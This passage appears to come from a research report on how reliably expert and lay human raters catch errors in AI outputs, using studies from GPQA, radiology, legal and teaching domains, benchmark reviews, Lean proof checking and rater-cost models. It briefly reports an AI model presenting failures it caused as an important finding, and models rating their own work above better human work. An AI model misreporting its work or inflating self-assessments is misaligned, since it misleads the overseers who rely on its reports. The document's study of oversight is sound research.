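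Searching with the model's own words is much less risky when the search is limited to a trustworthy document. Irons and colleagues' software selected paragraphs that matched the wording of the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. People who saw those paragraphs still detected about 81% of the errors. Because every paragraph came from the real article, a poor match could miss the relevant passage but could not falsely confirm the answer. When an answer summarizes a known source, giving raters that source is therefore safer than sending them to the web.

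Good sources help only raters who understand them. On hard science questions, non-experts get most answers wrong even when they can search the whole web.

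## Comparisons of experts with non-experts

GPQA, a question set that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023, shows that time and web search help people little if they lack the right training. Specialists wrote graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, intended to be too hard for people outside the field to answer even with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields. The people from other fields could search the whole web, earned large bonuses for correct answers, and spent an average of more than 35 minutes per question.

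On GPQA, the specialists were right 65% of the time and the outsiders 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so by the correction from the reading experiments the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Reading a whole QuALITY story is enough to find almost every answer, but a GPQA outsider may have had the page they needed open without recognizing it, or may not have known which concept to look up. With enough time an outsider could gain the expertise by taking a degree, but half an hour is very little compared with the time that takes.

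The gap between specialists and outsiders is probably wider on sound questions. In a quarter of the cases where specialists disagreed with the question's writer, they later identified a clear mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the specialists' score to 74%, and some of the other 26% of questions are probably flawed. If a fifth of all the questions were flawed and everyone could only guess at them, specialists would have answered 75% of the sound questions correctly and outsiders 36%.

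These people answered the questions themselves and never saw an AI model's answer, so the outsiders' 66% error rate is not a false positive rate. Seeing an answer might have helped the outsiders by naming the concept to look up, or misled them with a persuasive argument for the wrong option.

AI models now do better on these questions than the specialists did. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 96.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. That page also presents the human scores of 65% and 34% as Diamond scores, but the 65% comes from the full set. For Diamond, the researchers chose questions whose answers specialists had confirmed and which, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, at most one of three outsiders had answered correctly. Human scores on the subset would therefore partly reflect how the researchers selected it.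 Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguish them.

Sandwiching, which needs experts who are more capable than the model, therefore no longer works with these questions. Suppose a specialist is right on 80% of such questions, a model is right on 96%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 questions, only the specialist will be right on 32, and only the model will be right on 192. If a developer graded the model against the specialist's answers, most of the errors recorded for the model would be the specialist's. The specialist would be more useful checking the model's reasoning step by step.

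### Teaching experts and planted errors

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested how well experts notice errors in an AI system's judgments. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score and could revise their own. The researchers had shifted some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts to verify the scores because the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

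The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, where catching an error meant rating their agreement with the AI's score as 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They also objected to 10% of the correct scores. If 100 out of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, experts with these rates would object to 134 scores, and 90 of those objections would be mistaken.

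Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, which made the smaller errors hard to recognize. The scores that experts gave before seeing the AI's scores differed from the reference by an average of 0.87 points. The experiment had no lay group, so it can't show how much teaching experience helped. Dong and colleagues also removed planted errors that people could detect only with knowledge from outside the video, for which subject expertise would have mattered most.

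Experts seldom changed their scores after seeing the AI's, revising 21% where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Scoring the video first may have protected them, because they already had an opinion to compare with the AI's. It did not protect them from errors in the videos that they had missed themselves. One video about meiosis placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

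### Radiologists at different stages of training

Radiology suits comparisons of expertise because people at every stage of training can judge the same images. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one, correctly for the first ten and incorrectly for 12 of the next 40.

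Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all put mammograms in the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they did so 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% of the time, respectively, so even the very experienced readers got most of these mammograms wrong. A test that used only correct suggestions would have missed the difference between the groups.

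*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI system. Its suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the later mammograms. Radiologists might be more wary of a real system that failed that often, and less wary of one that rarely failed.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI system that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and the AI produced a false finding on ten of the scans. Because each reader judged the same artery on the same scan both times, the comparison isolates the AI's influence better than most studies do.

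When readers checked scans for aneurysms without the AI, the least and most experienced groups each confidently dismissed 63.3% of the places that the AI wrongly marked. With the AI, the least experienced group dismissed only 23.3%, while the most experienced still dismissed 63.3%. Extra time doesn't explain why the most experienced readers resisted the AI's errors, because they spent 118 seconds per scan with it, compared with 164 for the least experienced. Each group had only three people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The AI misled the least experienced readers more, but the AI also helped them find every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it.

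Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 written descriptions of breast imaging cases. Each description came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The residents were randomly assigned to one of two survey versions, which differed in which estimates were wrong. Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a correct estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, chose correctly in about 90% of cases whether the estimate was correct or wrong.

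| Study | Readers | Without a wrong AI output | With a wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

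The rows for Kim and colleagues give the share of false findings that readers confidently dismissed when the AI presented those findings and when readers had no AI. The other rows give the share of correct answers when the AI output was wrong and when it was correct.

Experience reduced the effect of wrong AI outputs in all three experiments, but by very different amounts. The advanced residents may have resisted so well because their task was easier. They read a description of the image, while the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had to interpret the images themselves. The wrong estimates the residents saw were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points.

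Expertise helped less in a larger experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. The radiologists were better at telling good advice from bad when they rated its quality, but wrong advice reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, whatever its label.

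Individuals in both groups varied widely around the averages. Among the radiologists, 28% made the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Another 28% of the radiologists rejected all the wrong advice, compared with 17% of the others. A developer who hires specialists will therefore still get some raters who accept every wrong output.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared physicians with advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. On cases where the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy fell from 64% without the AI to 58% with it, while the advanced practice providers' accuracy fell from 68% to 45%. The margins of error overlapped widely, so this is only weak evidence that medical training helped.

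### How expertise can protect a rater

An expert who can work out the answer can check the AI's output against it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked residents to rate their confidence in each risk estimate from 1 to 5. For wrong estimates, the median rating was 1 among advanced residents and 3 among early-stage residents. Many of the advanced residents evidently recognized that the estimate did not fit the case.

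Experts also know which details matter. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students had two minutes to look at the facts of a court case, then described the case from memory in a request for legal advice. Their descriptions were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. The task did not involve finding errors, but a rater who overlooks a decisive fact is unlikely to notice that an AI answer overlooks it too.

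Some errors also occur in predictable places. Two of the X-rays that Gaube and colleagues used showed problems behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss them. Wrong advice was especially harmful in these cases. Doctors who know about such blind spots can check them regardless of the advice.

Experts might also pay less attention to style, although there is little evidence for this. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed laypeople answers to patients' questions without saying who had written them. Physicians considered some of the AI answers less accurate, but the laypeople rated these about as highly as doctors' answers and were just as inclined to follow them. The laypeople also found the AI answers easier to understand. But medical experts, too, rated AI answers higher when they did not know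 the source.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same AI health answers. Laypeople had more difficulty understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. With Gemini, they had more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. Because there were so few raters, this shows only that lay impressions are an unreliable guide to accuracy.

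In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople who did not know the source of legal advice were more willing to act on it when it came from an AI model than when it came from lawyers. The study measured preference, so it does not show whether lawyers would have been better at spotting bad advice.

Many studies treat experts' verdicts as the correct answers, so they can't measure the experts' errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant made-up claims in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI system. The study found that cardiologists supervising the system usually identified such claims, but any claim that fooled every cardiologist would be missing from the count.

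### When experts are fooled

Citations that seem to support a wrong AI answer can persuade an expert to abandon a correct one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

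The citations may not have caused all of this difference, because the researchers did not randomly assign which citations appeared supportive. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a citation and to switch answers. These physicians gave up correct answers even after reading the cited text, so experts can still be misled when they have a source to check, if they misread it.

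Experts may also skip easy checks. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), an AI system for questions about research papers supplied full citations, but only one of the ten subject experts made a point of checking them. Others discovered wrong citations by accident. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a similar problem among mammogram readers. The share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those images less closely.

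In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for a Polish legal examination. The judgments seemed legally valid at first, even to the examination's jury, although some cited laws that did not exist. An expert with only a few minutes may not notice such errors.

General training in a field is not enough to catch an error that depends on one obscure fact. *MedFabric* (2026) gave three people with biomedical training 120 pairs of medical answers, in which a single changed word made one answer false. The evidence passages they saw often lacked the fact needed to spot the error. Their majority verdicts were barely better than guessing. The study selected pairs that were difficult for an AI judge, so ordinary errors would probably be easier to spot.

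An expert may also act on an AI output without believing it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding they doubted. A developer who counted only the follow-up recommendations would wrongly conclude that the AI had persuaded the radiologists.

### Experts differ in more than expertise

None of these studies assigned expertise at random, so patience or motivation may account for some of the differences between groups. Experts may also earn more for rating, and some of their advantage may come from spending longer on each answer. Some may come from practice at checking, which also seemed to help Jain and colleagues' lay raters.

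*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) held more of these factors constant than most studies. In it, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Both groups first completed the same training module, and they did not differ reliably in how long they spent on each judgment. The AI's label was right for 16 of every 20 items. The share of right labels that people followed can be calculated from their overall accuracy and their errors on items with wrong labels.

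| | Trained tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI labels | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Wrong AI labels followed | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Right AI labels followed (calculated) | 79% | 87% |

The tutors followed the AI's labels less often than the online participants did, whether the labels were right or wrong. They seem to have been warier of the AI without being better at recognizing its errors, and this lowered their overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. They were also no better than the online participants without AI, so their training had not made them experts at this task. However, the groups differed in other ways, including average age, which was 22 for the tutors and 39 for the online participants.

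The other studies rule out some explanations but not all. *LexPilot* gave both groups of students the same two minutes. Kim and colleagues compared each reader with and without the AI, so a reader's general carefulness affected both results. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared residents in the same specialty and randomized which cases had wrong estimates, but not which residents had reached the advanced stage. In GPQA, the outsiders' long searches and large bonuses make it unlikely that haste or lack of incentive explains their low score. The studies of teaching experts and dermatologists had no lay group.

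Researchers could control for more of these differences by having each expert work both inside and outside their own field. Chemists and biologists, for example, could judge the same wrong answers in both subjects, with the same pay and time budget:

benefit of expertise = [(chemists on chemistry − chemists on biology) + (biologists on biology − biologists on chemistry)] / 2

Suppose chemists catch 60% of the errors in chemistry and 35% in biology, while biologists catch 70% in biology and 35% in chemistry. The differences are 25 and 35 percentage points, so the estimated benefit of expertise is their average, 30 points. If errors in biology are easier for everyone to catch, this reduces the chemists' difference and increases the biologists' by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. General patience also cancels out, because each person is compared with themselves. Some of the estimated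 benefit could still come from extra effort, since people may work harder on the subject they chose.

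## Records of expert checking in practice

The experts in those studies judged material that researchers had prepared, usually with a known answer. People who check exam questions, reports or mathematical proofs for actual use seldom have an answer key. Their records show how long they spent and, if someone rechecked the material later, some of what they missed.

### Five minutes for a graduate-level question

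Developers compare AI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, and treat its official answers as correct. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and others with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and people with a graduate degree in the subject reviewed them.

Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organizers estimated three to five minutes per review, and each question had one to three reviews in the first round. Reviewers mainly judged whether a question was original, difficult and precise, which they could often do without solving it. In a second round, the organizers and the most thorough reviewers chose the final questions.

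Reviewers received about 13,000 questions. Reviewing each one once for four minutes takes about 870 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person.

Wrong answers were probably common among these questions because the organizers advanced only questions that leading AI models failed. If the contributor's answer was wrong, a model that solved the question correctly was also marked as failing, so nearly every question with a wrong answer would have passed this test. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to produce the 13,000 questions that passed. If 5% of those attempts had a wrong answer and all of them passed, they would account for 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%. The true share is unknown, and some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but even a low error rate among contributors could leave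 reviewers with many errors to find.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Using human review and AI analysis, it concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of them (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting less than a millisecond. FutureHouse objected that oganesson hardly counts as part of the Earth's matter and that chemists don't expect it to behave like a noble gas, or even to be a gas. A reviewer with only five minutes could easily have mistaken the answer for a clever trick.

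Phan and colleagues responded with their own review and put the disputed share at about 18%. They had several experts judge each question and let the question's author answer objections. Their figures show how much the share depends on the rule for counting a question as disputed.

| Questions | What counted as a dispute | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology, text only (FutureHouse) | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
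| Biology, chemistry and health (Phan and colleagues) | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| The same | Disagreement remains after several reviews and the author's reply | 18% |
| Whole public set (Phan and colleagues) | Disagreement remains after review and the author's reply | 15.4% |

Most of the gap between 29% and 18% could therefore come from the rule. Phan and colleagues have a good argument for using several experts, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that supported the answer. They also point out that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may be unable to confirm. But the author's reply may talk a reviewer out of a sound objection as well as correct a hasty one.

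Even at the lower figure, with 18% of the official answers in these subjects wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 82%. A model could score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers.

After publishing the questions, the organizers offered rewards to people who reported errors and recruited students to solve a sample in full. They also planned a version that they would keep correcting. Faults in question sets are not unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight other tests of AI models in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

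### Nearly two hours to review a day's work

Professional work takes much longer to check than an exam answer. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one was better or both were equally good. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

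OpenAI put the average time to do a task at 404 minutes and the average time to review a result at 109 minutes. The checking ratio is the time needed to check a piece of work divided by the time a skilled person needs to do it:

checking ratio = 109 / 404 = 0.27

A manager can use this ratio to decide whether it is worth trying the AI first. Suppose an expert reviews the AI's result and does the whole task herself if she rejects it. If w is the share of results she accepts, the average time per task is:

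109 + (1 − w) × 404 minutes

The average time is less than 404 minutes only if she accepts more than 27% of the results. If she accepts 47.6%, the average falls to 321 minutes, about a fifth less. The calculation assumes that she never accepts bad work. If she does, the apparent saving includes the time she should have spent redoing it.

The GDPval graders' verdicts were not very consistent. Two graders who judged the same work agreed about 71% of the time. If every verdict were simply right or wrong, and graders made their mistakes independently, each grader's accuracy a would satisfy:

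a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives an accuracy of about 82%. The true figure could be higher, because professionals can reasonably disagree about which of two good reports is better. Graders also had a human expert's version to compare with the AI's, which might reveal a missing section or an implausible total. A rater judging new work has no such version, so 0.27 may be too low for her.

### The person who already knows the answer

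Checking can take much less time when the checker did the original work. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), an editor at the newspaper Bergens Tidende estimates that reporters take between a few seconds and two minutes to check AI summaries of their own stories, and that an editor's check adds a minute or two. Writing the summary by hand takes three to five minutes.

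Nobody timed this work, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research center. If the estimates are right, the reporter's check takes at most two thirds of the time needed to write a summary, and often far less. With the editor's check, checking could take longer than writing, although an editor would probably also look at a human-written summary.

The editor guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and reports that made-up facts almost never appear. A colleague at the company that owns the newspaper told Trattner that made-up facts were surprisingly common in AI-generated content generally. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors and that someone who knows the story may find the remaining errors faster.

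Office workers often have to check work on subjects they have not researched. Trattner cites a survey of 1,150 American employees, who spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. These documents were longer than a news summary, so familiarity can't explain all of the difference in time. But most raters are more like the office workers, because they did not write the source material and must first work out what a good answer would contain.

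### Staff who graded work from their own jobs

Epoch AI's staff graded AI models on tasks from their own jobs, which they knew well. In the first round, six models tried 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff judged the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

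A result that met 65% of the requirements was not usable until someone had found and fixed each mistake. Hong and colleagues would have rejected the work on every one of these tasks, or sent it back for revision, if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

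A rater who saw only the finished report might well have believed that finding, because the number was real and the models' abilities would have seemed a reasonable explanation for it. To notice the error, she would have had to look at the settings or the empty outputs, and to know that such a limit can cause empty outputs. An expert who had run similar experiments would probably check for this early.

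*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch AI's November tests of six newer models. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2. Grading by hand revealed this gap, though the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of automatically graded tests.

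The models also rated their own output above better human work. If Epoch AI had let them do the grading to save staff time, it would probably have overestimated how good they were.

This kind of grading is expensive, and 11 tasks from one organization are a small sample. The staff also decided what counted as good work, including house style. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one, and another organization might have objected less to the clutter. The faulty experiment is stronger evidence, because the missing answers would have misled readers at any organization.

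### More proofs than readers

AI models now write mathematical proofs faster than specialists can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

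A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Someone who read only one of those two could have checked its reasoning carefully and still approved a faulty result. Readers with little time should therefore start with the papers that others build on.

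The withdrawn papers make up 0.4% of the release, but that counts only papers in which somebody found a fatal error within a day. If 45% of the papers come with proof code that a computer can check, roughly 400 do not. If a specialist needs 20 hours for each of those, reading them all once would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Most of them also need a specialist in a particular branch of mathematics, so not every available mathematician could check them.

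A smaller exercise shows that specialists can be wrong about short proofs too. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already found proofs of about five pages or less, which they kept encrypted while AI developers tried the questions.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten and, after consulting experts, initially considered six of them likely to be correct. It concluded that one of those six, its solution to the second question, was wrong after the organizers published their comments and other mathematicians examined the attempts. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia had solved six of the ten according to most of the experts who assessed it, though they disagreed about one of the six.

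Ten questions are far too few to estimate how often specialists approve a wrong proof. First Proof also made checking easier than usual, because the organizers could compare the attempts with their own proofs. Readers checking a proof of a previously unsolved problem have no earlier proof to compare it with.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows logically from what came before. In Lean, a widely used checker, a person or an AI model writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program then tests every step against the definitions, the theorems already proved and a few basic axioms. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. A sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscript would normally make a later step fail.

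A persuasive explanation cannot change the result of a Lean check, just as it cannot change the result of running a program. But a Lean check covers every case of the theorem, while running a program tests only the inputs somebody tried. A rater needs neither time nor expertise to tell whether the proof establishes the formal statement.

The expert still has to check whether the formal statement is the intended one. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might write this in Lean as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes p and q, with p smaller than q, for which p − q is at most 2". The subtraction is the wrong way round, so every pair meets the condition, because p − q is negative in ordinary arithmetic and 0 in Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. The statement is then little more than the claim that there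 are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved, and Lean would accept a short, valid proof of it.

A reader checking a result proved in Lean has to examine the theorem's statement and every definition it uses. She should also have Lean list the axioms behind the proof, because an author can add the difficult part as an assumption. She can skip the proof itself, however long it is, which greatly reduces the work when the theorem uses standard definitions that many people have already examined. If the theorem needs a new theory, the definitions may run to many pages that only a specialist can judge.

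OpenAI's proof of the Yang-Mills problem, a question in mathematical physics, shows how much reading a checker can save. The written version is 1,147 pages long and would take about 190 hours to read at ten minutes a page. According to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026), physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the written one was still unreleased. The problem asks for an exact mathematical construction of a theory that physicists use, so someone who knows the physics has to judge whether the formal definitions describe that theory.

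Later in November, Anthropic posted a Lean formalization of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture, and credited it to a Claude model. Linford (2026) reports in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that mathematicians had not yet checked it. If Lean accepts the proof, they can begin by comparing the formal definitions of VP and VNP with the standard ones.

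Few other tasks allow such a clean division of labor. Nobody can write down in formal language everything a good legal brief or nursing care plan must contain, so a professional still has to read the whole document.

### Errors that nobody found

Bergens Tidende knows of no critical mistake in the AI summaries it has published, but its records would not include a mistake that the reporter, the editor and the readers all missed. Planting errors would help to estimate how many are missed, but only for the kinds of errors that the experimenters think of.

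Two independent checks of the same work provide another estimate. Suppose one expert finds 12 errors in a long report, another finds 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The second expert found 6 of the first expert's 12 errors, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Her 10 errors would then be half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the experts found 16 different errors, which leaves an estimated total of about 4 that both missed. The estimate is usually too low, because some errors are harder to see than others and both experts tend to miss the same ones. A convincing error that fools everybody appears on neither expert's list, so it hardly affects the calculation.

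The records also lack a comparison group. All the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam worked under the five-minute rule, so nobody knows how many wrong answers they would have caught in an hour. FutureHouse's audit doesn't show this either, because its checkers differed from the original reviewers in tools and purpose as well as time.

The organizers could have tested the five-minute rule by choosing 400 of the 13,000 questions at random and having reviewers spend an hour on each. This would have taken 400 hours, less than half the time needed for one quick review of every question. They could then have estimated, before publication, how often a longer review would reject an answer that the quick one had accepted.

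## What a reliable rating costs as tasks get longer

An hour of review per question is affordable for an exam. AI models now also produce work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a careful verdict on one such output can cost hundreds of dollars. The bill for a set of ratings is the product of four numbers:

cost = number of outputs × raters per output × hourly pay × hours per check

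Tripling the number of raters costs as much as tripling each rater's time, but the benefits can be very different. In Bowman and colleagues' study, pooling the votes of four hurried readers barely improved accuracy, even though together they spent about as long on each QuALITY story as one person needs to read it.

### Twenty questions for one reading

Pang and colleagues paid timed readers $2.25 for ten QuALITY questions plus an average bonus of $1.03, or about $0.33 per judgment. Untimed readers earned $6.50 for the 20 questions on a passage plus an average bonus of $8.13, or about $0.73 per judgment. Both groups earned $16 to $17 an hour, so the untimed judgments cost more almost entirely because they took longer.

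A careful judgment cost only 2.2 times as much as a hurried one because the cost of one reading was spread over 20 questions. If there had been only one question about the story, a careful judgment would have cost at most the full $14.63, or 45 times as much as a hurried one. A fairer estimate is $4 to $8, for 15 to 30 minutes of reading at $16 an hour, since answering one question is quicker than answering 20. A gold label from three such readers would cost $12 to $24.

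Some raters of AI outputs can also use one reading for several ratings. InstructGPT's raters ranked several answers to the same prompt, so they had to understand each prompt only once. Raters of long programming tasks can do this less, because every attempt is different code that somebody has to read to reach one verdict.

Paying raters more per hour does not make up for giving them too little time. Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct three-minute verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At the readers' error rates on the trained models' answers, that averages $2.12 to $2.28 per verdict, six to seven times the cost of a hurried QuALITY judgment. These readers still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers.

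How raters are paid can also affect the confidence they report. Programmers in the same study earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. A programmer whose chance of being right is p therefore expects 1 + 8p dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2p for claiming 75% confidence. Claiming certainty pays better whenever p is above one in six, so even someone tossing a coin would earn most by doing so. The researchers wanted to discourage people from staying undecided, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. A developer who wants an expert to check the outputs that raters are unsure about needs to pay raters so that they earn most by reporting their true confidence.

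### What expert raters earn

Experts cost several times as much as QuALITY's readers did. Recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

Those are high-end offers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, gives a median of $90 an hour on December 4, 2026 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. The same site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $60 an hour for roles evaluating software, with typical pay from $35 to $140. Rates for the same field vary widely between recruiting platforms, partly because they hire in different countries.

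| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |

Expert raters can therefore reasonably be assumed to earn $100 an hour, though a developer may also have to pay the platform that recruits them. For comparison, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine estimate that each leading laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-made training data.

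### Three ways the bill could grow

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

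Suppose a developer wants 10,000 ratings of work at the time horizon, with one rater per output, paid $100 an hour. If checking a task takes a quarter of the time needed to do it, each rating now takes 6.75 hours and costs $675. The table shows how the total cost would change if the trend continued for two years and checking time grew in proportion to task time, grew in proportion to its square root, or stayed the same.

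| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 27 hours | 272 hours | 2,740 hours |
| Checking takes a quarter of task time | $6.75 million | $68 million | $686 million |
| Checking grows with the square root of task time | $6.75 million | $21 million | $68 million |
| Checking time stays constant | $6.75 million | $6.75 million | $6.75 million |

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts. With three raters per output, every figure triples, and the highest becomes $2.1 billion.

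The assumption that rating takes a fixed quarter of the time needed to do the task has the most direct support, because GDPval's professional graders needed 27% of that time. But those tasks averaged less than seven hours, and the ratio might be quite different for a project lasting seven weeks. It could fall if long projects contain a lot of routine work that a rater can skim, or rise if the rater has to understand how hundreds of parts fit together.

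Checking time can grow more slowly if a rater can go straight to the parts that matter. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw three selected paragraphs worked faster than people with the whole article. The number of tests needed to expose a faulty program depends on how often it fails, not on how long it is. These results show that raters don't always have to read everything, but they don't show how checking time grows as tasks get longer, so the square root is only a convenient middle case.

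The time people spend checking can realistically stay constant as tasks get longer if a machine checks the work, as the Lean proof checker does for mathematics. An expert still has to confirm that each formal statement means what it should. If that takes an hour at $100 an hour, 10,000 statements cost $1 million, however long the proofs are. The expert's time stays constant only if the statements and definitions do not grow along with the proofs.

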